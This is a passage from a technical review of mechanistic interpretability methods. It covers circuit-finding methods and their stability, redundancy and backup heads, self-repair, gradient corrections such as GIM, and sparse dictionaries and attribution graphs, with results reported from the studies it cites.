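Component-level circuits were therefore consistent but not specific, while neuron-level circuits were the reverse. Using averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

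The component-level necessity scores are hard to interpret because the components outside a circuit may not form a suitable control. EAP-IG's circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, so no set outside it can have the same mix of components. A low score is also ambiguous, because necessity is zero if the circuit and the control are both essential and removing either destroys the behaviour.

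The specificity gap has a similar problem. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks probably can't do any of the tasks, so the gap will be near zero whichever task the blocks were chosen for. Results from smaller circuits give this explanation some support. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

They also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one task used, counting only components that appeared in the circuit for every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components used only for addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads sent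 most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text on every task.

Keeping only the features that recur across examples can miss those that choose the answer, as it did on IOI. Removing the neurons that IOI examples shared left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same for features from sparse dictionaries in Gemma-2-2B, where removing the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%. But when they removed each example's own top features, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

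Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required a long answer or several steps.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

Even a single method can return different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with EAP. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model itself, and EAP's gradient estimate adds more.

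Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to tell strong edges from weak ones, but not to tell which edges belong just above the cutoff and which just below. A circuit could therefore have a stable core and still gain and lose many edges near the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues note that their overlap measure can't detect such a core because it counts every edge equally.

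They created 100 resampled datasets by drawing prompts with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each. Across GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. The average was 0.790 for fresh datasets from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement, so its average isn't directly comparable with the other two. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

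Better scoring can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG weights every step along the path between two prompts equally, even if most of the activation's change happens in one step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second, with gradients of 2 and 0. EAP-IG scores it 1.0. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step, which gives 1.8. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits their method found from different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, with comparable faithfulness.

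More precise scores don't help when the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement examples in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. A circuit averaged over all the templates would mix the two mechanisms.

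Sun found a similar pattern in how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers. He divided the problems by the number of digits in each operand and compared the edge scores for the resulting 64 subtasks. Problems with the longer number first formed a different cluster from those with the longer number second. Swapping the operands could also change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Since the behaviour changes too, the differences in edge scores are unlikely to be only estimation noise.

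Some apparent instability comes from the faithfulness ratio. If swapping the prompts shifts the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores on individual examples usually came from small denominators like this one, and they consider this variation mostly harmless.

### A wrong method or several faithful circuits

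EAP-IG and RelP may disagree because one of them is less accurate, in which case exact tests could identify which one. Alternatively, the model may have several circuits that reproduce the behaviour equally well, in which case better measurement wouldn't single one out.

Some of the disagreement between RelP and EAP-IG may arise because they measure different things. Li and Subramani's version of RelP holds attention weights constant, so it assigns no attribution to a head that acts only by changing where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way. This version's scores also estimate denoising effects, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the two prompts.

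Li and Subramani compared the two estimates with each other but not with exact patching, which is feasible at the component level. Testing all 234 components of Gemma-2-2B on 200 prompt pairs would take 46,800 patched runs. This would show which method better predicts the effects of single components, but not which circuit is better as a whole.

Méloux and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a task can have several equally faithful circuits. They ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two of the resulting circuits, with 28 and 10 edges, gave different answers from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts respectively, but shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). However, the error rate may not be sensitive enough to distinguish such small circuits. On IOI, the same seven configurations also gave very different circuits,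 but these disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether several faithful circuits exist.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data couldn't determine a unique circuit. Their experiments measure instability. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability, as they argued in earlier work, but noise and approximation error could also produce it.

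The EAP-IG and RelP circuits probably differ because the methods measure different things, but no one has yet compared both with exact patching. Even exact scores wouldn't always identify a unique circuit, because a model with redundant heads can have several equally faithful ones.

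## Redundant mechanisms and one-at-a-time tests

When either of two heads can do a job alone, patching them exactly, one at a time, gives both a score of zero. A more accurate gradient estimate doesn't help, because it only approximates those zero scores more closely.

### OR gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. Their toy example is a one-layer transformer in which two heads, with outputs $x$ and $y$, feed the function

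$$f(x, y) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the clean run both heads output 1, so $f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$. Setting $x$ to zero gives $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0)$, which is still 1, and the same holds for $y$. Setting both to zero gives $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 0$. Each head has an effect of 0 alone, and together they have an effect of 1.

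The function is flat at $(1, 1)$, so the gradient there is also 0 and the curvature correction adds nothing. Integrated gradients along one head's path give 0 too, because the gradient is 0 at every point on the path. All of these methods correctly predict what happens when one head stops working, but it is a mistake to treat that prediction as a measure of the head's importance.

Starting from the corrupted run, where both heads output 0, gives the opposite result. Restoring either head raises $f$ from 0 to 1, and the gradient at $(0, 0)$ is 1 for each head. Denoising therefore finds both heads, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits.

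Chen and colleagues describe two other gates. An AND gate, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, needs both inputs, and an ADDER gate, such as $x + y$, sums them. The table shows the size of the effect each test would assign to a single input, and the last row shows the effect of removing both inputs.

| Test | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input from the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
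| Gradient estimate from the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore one input in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient estimate from the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove random subsets, each input with probability $p$ | $p$ | $1 - p$ | 1 |
| Remove both inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Random-subset patching detects an OR gate only weakly when $p$ is small, and the signal shrinks quickly as redundancy grows. If any one of $k$ heads is enough to produce the behavior, removing one changes the output only when the subset contains all the others, so its apparent effect is $p^{k-1}$. For three heads and $p = 0.01$, that is 0.0001.

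### The cost of testing combinations

The direct solution is to remove components together. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes about ten seconds per prompt at a thousand forward passes per second. Testing all of the model's roughly 680 million pairs of MLP neurons would take nearly eight days per prompt at the same speed. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs, and testing each pair requires a forward pass through a much larger model.

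Testing pairs also isn't enough when three heads are interchangeable, because removing any two leaves the third. Curvature methods require many computations too. Zhang and Wang note that measuring the interactions between $n$ components would take a number of Hessian-vector products proportional to $n^2$. In the toy OR gate, even these products would be zero, because the function is flat around the clean run.

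Removing a whole group takes only one run per prompt once a researcher knows which components to put in it, but finding those components takes much more computation.

### Combining noising and denoising

Because the two directions of patching reveal different gates, Chen and colleagues run both and compare the results. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate. To obtain a single circuit, they ask it to match the full model in both directions:

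$$\min_C \; D\big(G(x) \,\|\, C(x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(G(\tilde{x}) \,\|\, C(\tilde{x}, x)\big)$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, $G$ is the full model and $D$ measures the difference in output. In the first term, the circuit $C$ runs on the clean prompt, while every edge outside $C$ carries activations from the corrupted prompt. The second term swaps the two prompts.

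This roughly doubles the compute for a greedy search such as ACDC or for a learned mask. It adds less to edge attribution patching (EAP), which already processes both prompts and needs only one more backward pass. That raises EAP's compute from the equivalent of four forward passes per prompt pair to six.

The standard noising versions of these methods give different results on OR gates. EAP misses both edges because it scores each one while the other is still active. ACDC keeps whichever edge it tests last. A learned mask usually keeps one edge too, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. Keeping one edge is optimal under the objective of these searches, since a second edge makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

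Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that fewer backup components remained in the model. The gap was widest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less when the search was repeated with different random seeds. For the learned mask on IOI, the difference between repeated circuits fell by about 8 edges at a circuit size of 100 and about 510 edges at 5,000.

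The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits overall, and more faithful for EAP. Denoising alone gave less faithful circuits because it missed parts of AND gates. A researcher who compared only ACDC's faithfulness scores would see little reason to run both noising and denoising.

The estimate of how common redundancy is varies with the method used to find the circuit. In ACDC's circuits, about a third of the edges were OR edges. EAP and learned masks found far fewer, partly because they select edges by individual effect, and an OR gate's effect is spread over its edges, so each edge has only a small effect. ADDER gates contributed most to the output with every method. The classification also depends on comparing noising and denoising circuits of similar size. If the denoising circuit is much larger, its extra ADDER edges will look like OR edges.

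The roles of the gates in IOI make the classification more plausible. The OR gates that ACDC found mostly combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that an induction head needs. When Chen and colleagues removed one edge from an OR gate, the output barely changed, as expected if the remaining edges can substitute for it.

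Running both directions can still miss redundancy in the middle of a longer mechanism. Suppose either A or B can supply a signal, and the output needs both this signal and a second one from C. Removing A from the clean run changes nothing because B remains, and restoring A in the corrupted run changes nothing because C is still missing. A and B therefore score zero in both directions, and so do their gradients. Chen and colleagues exclude this case when they analyze what each direction recovers, because they assume that the gate connects directly to the output.

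### Backup heads

The best-known evidence of redundancy in a real model comes from the IOI study. Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, expecting the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those heads removed and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They chose the eight with the largest direct effect and named them backup name movers.

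Before the removal, four of these eight heads resembled name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mainly copied the subject's name, so a researcher could not have identified them as a group from their normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the three name movers together, but only because they had already worked out that those three had the same function. Without that knowledge, the search would have been infeasible, because there are 11 name movers and backups in total and GPT-2 small has about 9 quadrillion possible sets of 11 heads.

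Measuring faithfulness did not reveal the backup heads. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas their 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But when they removed the name movers from both the simpler circuit and the full model, only the full model kept working.

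### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, which favours redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

In one study, researchers used 1,209 factual prompts to compare each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since damaging one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

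Later layers partly compensated for the ablated layer in two ways. In one example, after researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which tend to lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 2.0 would have a measured total effect of only about 0.6.

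McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why ablating a component can't distinguish erasure from backup. Suppose one component outputs $x$ and a later one adds $f$ to it. If $f = -x$, the later component erases the earlier one's output when the model runs normally, and the sum is 0 with or without the earlier component. If $f$ is normally 0 but takes $x$'s usual value once $x$ is removed, the later component is a backup that preserves the behaviour by keeping the sum at its usual value. The earlier component's total effect is zero in both cases.

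### Whether self-repair changes the ranking

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extends the study of self-repair from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

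"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in several model families, including in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of training text. The repair was rarely complete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which no one would describe as a backup. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the change in the logit due to this step and the head's direct effect is

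$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

where $\Delta \text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure a rough guide because the fractions are so noisy. Zero ablation changes the scale most, which is another reason to avoid it.

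Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly erase a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. A few neurons usually accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Averaging over many prompts could therefore make these neurons look unimportant.

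Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete self-repair often does little harm to circuit analysis. Researchers only need to decide which components to include in a circuit, and a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. If a head has an effect of 1.0 and later layers repair 70% of it, the measured effect is 0.3, still well above a typical head's 0.02. They acknowledge that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can change whether borderline components are included.

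IOI is such a narrow set, and removing all three name movers causes only a 5% drop, which shows nearly complete compensation. The argument also covers only heads whose removal the model compensates for. Even if the name movers stay at the top of the ranking, the backup heads can have almost no effect until the name movers are removed. Freezing later heads during a test, as path patching to the logits does, restores the name movers' measured effects but doesn't reveal the backups.

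### Repair as a standing opposition

Most of these studies compared a normal run with an ablated one, which doesn't show whether a later component switched on after the ablation or had been responding to the earlier component all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the size of the intervention to find out.

They asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to values between and beyond their activations on the two statements:

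$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where $m$ is the average of a core neuron's two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original one. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's activation.

In a conventional ablation, the researcher doesn't choose the dose. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes its activation past its value on the false statement. Two studies that both "remove" a component can therefore cause different amounts of apparent repair.

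At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later direction $r$, such as a neuron, by replacing its activation with the partner's and recording how much support the correct verdict lost. They fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, and 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. The other 16 passed on the core's signal.

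One counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how this can look like repair. On true statements, its fitted line has an intercept of −0.332 and a slope of −0.727. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the normal run, which pushes against the correct verdict, and −0.33 when the core's signal is gone. Its contribution rises by 0.73 because it was already opposing the core, and the ablation removes most of what it was opposing. Researchers who compared only these two runs might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the ablation.

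The evidence for a gradual response is good, but the evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 to within about 9% of each direction's range, but a quadratic curve and interpolation between neighbouring measurements both predicted them better. The response levels off beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so 52 to 16 isn't an estimate of how common counterweights are in general.

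They repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes, and five of the seven were backup name movers. L10H7, a head that lowers the correct name's logit, responded most strongly. Its slope was −0.886, seven times that of the strongest backup head. Much of the apparent repair in IOI may therefore come from this one head lowering the correct name's logit less.

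A component with a negative slope can still be a real backup. In the toy OR gate, $y$ contributes $1 - x$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as $x$ falls from 1 to 0, so the definition above would make $y$ a counterweight. The contribution in the normal run distinguishes the two cases, because it is negative for an opposing component and zero for an idle backup. The counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues feature in each of the four models did oppose the verdict in the normal run, but some of the directions they tested had no effect until the core changed.

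Single-component patching correctly measures a component's effect when the apparent repair is only a later component ceasing to oppose it. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net effect in the working model is 0.3, and no backup takes over when the head is removed. The opposing neuron is also easier to find than a backup, because it already affects the output and a single test on the undamaged model can detect it. Attribution patching may still misestimate the head's effect, because opposing routes cause that method's cancellation errors.

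Ahmad and colleagues also found that the more closely a core neuron's output weights aligned with a later direction's input weights, the larger the slope tended to be in magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Calculating this alignment needs no forward passes, so it could suggest which components to test together. But it predicted a direction's ordinary effect about as well, so it may not pick out repair in particular.

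Their results do not solve the problem of joint tests. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the later directions by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone, because when only one was changed, the other still carried part of the signal. Testing one core neuron at a time therefore understated the response. The dose measurements come from one task with a one-word answer and from IOI.

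### Redundant attention

Redundancy can also occur inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that puts half of its attention on each of two tokens carrying the same information. Lowering the attention score of one token makes the softmax shift weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. Only lowering both scores moves attention to a token with different content.

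The gradient disappears for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, and let $g_j$ be how much the output would change per unit of that weight. The gradient for the token's score $a_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit. If every token with substantial weight has the same $g$, the differences are zero. This isn't the saturation that affects a head with nearly all of its attention on one token, because here the weights can be far from both 0 and 1. The softmax correction in AtP\* can't fix it either, because the gain for one token cancels the loss for the other even when the new weights are exact.

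Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax there at a higher temperature, which divides the scores by a constant and spreads the weights more evenly. Tokens with different content then receive enough weight for the differences in $g$ to affect the gradient.

Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0, and the tokens' contents are worth 1, 1 and 0 to the output. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the output by only 0.009, and lowering both reduces it by 0.32. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 0.036 when both are lowered. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues use, the modified gradient predicts about 0.12, which is still too small but more than three times the ordinary estimate.

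GIM also holds the normalisation factor constant, as relevance patching does, which removes the repair that normalisation causes. In addition, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make a query and by 5 to make a key, the product of the query and key is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts 360 because it counts the input's influence once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues note that halving is too crude when a component affects one of the two quantities much more than the other.

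GIM needs no extra passes, so it takes about as much compute as plain attribution patching. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, its average area under the faithfulness curve was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain EAP. It scored highest in ten of the eleven combinations of model and task. But an area of 2.13 means the circuits exaggerated the behaviour to about twice its normal strength on average. When scored by distance from the full model, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at separating components that help from those that hinder, which raises only the area score.

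It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling redundant attention. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested how well GIM identified important input words, a task that takes less compute than finding circuits. For yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature change, to 0.37 without the fixed normalisation and to 0.09 without the halving. For fact-checking in Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the temperature change raised the score from 0.51 to 0.62. AttnLRP, an existing relevance method, beat GIM on the same kind of test for several combinations of model and dataset.

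GIM did much worse when Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with exact patching of single heads. Its errors were larger than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, its error for the five most important heads was 55%, compared with 18% for plain attribution patching. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM's error was slightly smaller but it identified fewer of the right heads.

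GIM does badly in this comparison because it works as its designers intended. In the three-token example, GIM estimates an effect of about 0.06 for each high score. Exact patching of one score gives 0.009, so by that standard GIM overestimates the effect almost sevenfold, although it underestimates each token's share of the joint effect. Edin and colleagues instead removed the two largest attention scores together in cases of redundant attention, and their modified gradient matched the result better than the ordinary gradient did.

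GIM assumes that every intervention affects all the interchangeable tokens at once. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, because an earlier component may change attention to only one of those tokens. The ordinary gradient is then more accurate, and GIM can rank an unimportant component too high. Single-component patching can't detect this error, since it gives low scores to redundant and irrelevant components alike. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ablate the suspected group together.

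## Sparse dictionaries: training cost and what the reconstruction leaves out

The methods described so far test parts that the model already has, such as heads and neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher can locate an important neuron without learning what it does. The features in a sparse dictionary are usually easier to interpret. For example, one feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can reuse a trained dictionary for many questions, but every answer depends on which features the dictionary learned.

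### Three kinds of dictionary

The simplest kind is the sparse autoencoder. It reads an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, converts it to a much longer list of feature values $f(x)$, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which describes a suite of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two steps as

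$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

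where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. As with the edges in a learned mask, this price removes weak signals, because a feature stays off unless it lowers the squared error by more than $\lambda$.

The squared error measures how large the missing part of an activation is, regardless of how much it affects the output. Training can therefore leave out a small part that strongly influences later layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope for Gemma 3, addressed this by fine-tuning some of its dictionaries with an extra loss term that penalises changes in the model's predictions.

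A transcoder reads the residual stream before an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It stands in for the block's computation, so a researcher can trace a feature to a later one without going through the block's nonlinear function. A cross-layer transcoder covers the whole model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the predicted output of MLP block $\ell$ as

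$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature values at layer $\ell'$. The loss adds the squared errors of all layers to a sparsity penalty.

The cross-layer design helps because models often strengthen the same signal across several layers. Separate transcoders need a feature for it at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. However, the shorter path may misdescribe the model. In another example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this interaction.

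### What training costs

The table lists the training scale of several dictionaries. The one for GPT-4 comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024).

| Dictionary | Part of the model covered | Features | Scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some of 27B | over 30 million in more than 400 dictionaries | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |
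| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B (estimate by Ameisen and colleagues) | all MLP blocks | 2 million | 210 hours on one H100 GPU |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B (same estimate) | all MLP blocks | 5 million | 3,844 hours on one H100 GPU |
| GPT-4 dictionary (Gao and colleagues) | one layer | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder (Ameisen and colleagues) | all MLP blocks | 30 million | about 16 billion tokens |

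Google DeepMind (2024) also reported that Gemma Scope took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Storing the activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still found that storing activations took far fewer resources than regenerating them for each dictionary.

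A university group can afford to train a single dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU chips, so training a dictionary of 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the two cross-layer transcoders in the table would cost about $630 and $11,500. These figures exclude failed runs and the search for good training settings. However, Lieberum and colleagues state that the cost of full suites limits research outside industry.

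Cross-layer transcoders need especially large amounts of compute in deep models, because every layer writes to all later ones. In a straightforward implementation, the compute grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues brought this closer to linear growth with code that skips inactive features. They still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, although they trained single-layer dictionaries for models with up to 27 billion.

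Outsiders can't train dictionaries for closed models because they don't have the activations. For open models, they can reuse dictionaries that others have trained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for the tracing method described below. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the library began with Gemma-2-2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model and later added Qwen3-4B.

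Training the cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B took an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A forward pass of the model on a 20-token prompt takes roughly $10^{11}$, so the same compute would be enough for about 3.7 billion patched runs. With that many runs, researchers could patch each of the model's roughly 240,000 MLP neurons on 100 prompt pairs for about 150 behaviours. Attribution patching would cover the same neurons with the equivalent of 400 forward passes per behaviour. A dictionary therefore can't realistically save compute, and researchers train one because they want interpretable features.

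### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Replace the MLP blocks.** The researcher substitutes the transcoder for every MLP block and leaves the attention blocks in place. The result is the replacement model.
2. **Fit it to the prompt.** They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model had on this prompt. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as error nodes. The replacement's output now matches the original's exactly.
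3. **Compute the edges.** With everything else frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
4. **Prune.** They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
5. **Group and label.** They read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and combine features that play the same role.
6. **Intervene.** They change the grouped features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

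The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's value and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the linear routes between them. If the source has a value of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the target's input. The researcher needs one backward pass for each target. With about 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt takes around 2,000 backward passes, though they can stop after processing the most influential features.

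For pruning, they take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $\bar{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

Pruning uses absolute values, which can't cancel, so it avoids the cancellation errors of attribution patching. But it keeps some features whose opposing routes leave almost no net effect. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence and removes about nine in ten nodes. On one acronym prompt, moving from a 95% setting to the default reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to influential nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

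The error nodes make the replacement look more accurate than it is. Without them and without frozen attention, the replacement built with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

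### How often the graphs helped

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct route between Dallas and Austin, which fits the weaker interpretation that the model had memorised a link between them.

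To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, because the intervention changed the original model's answer in the specific way the graph predicted.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Once the transcoder was trained, an experienced researcher could usually get a general understanding of a graph in one to two hours, and validation took additional time. Researchers' time may therefore limit the number of prompts studied more than compute does.

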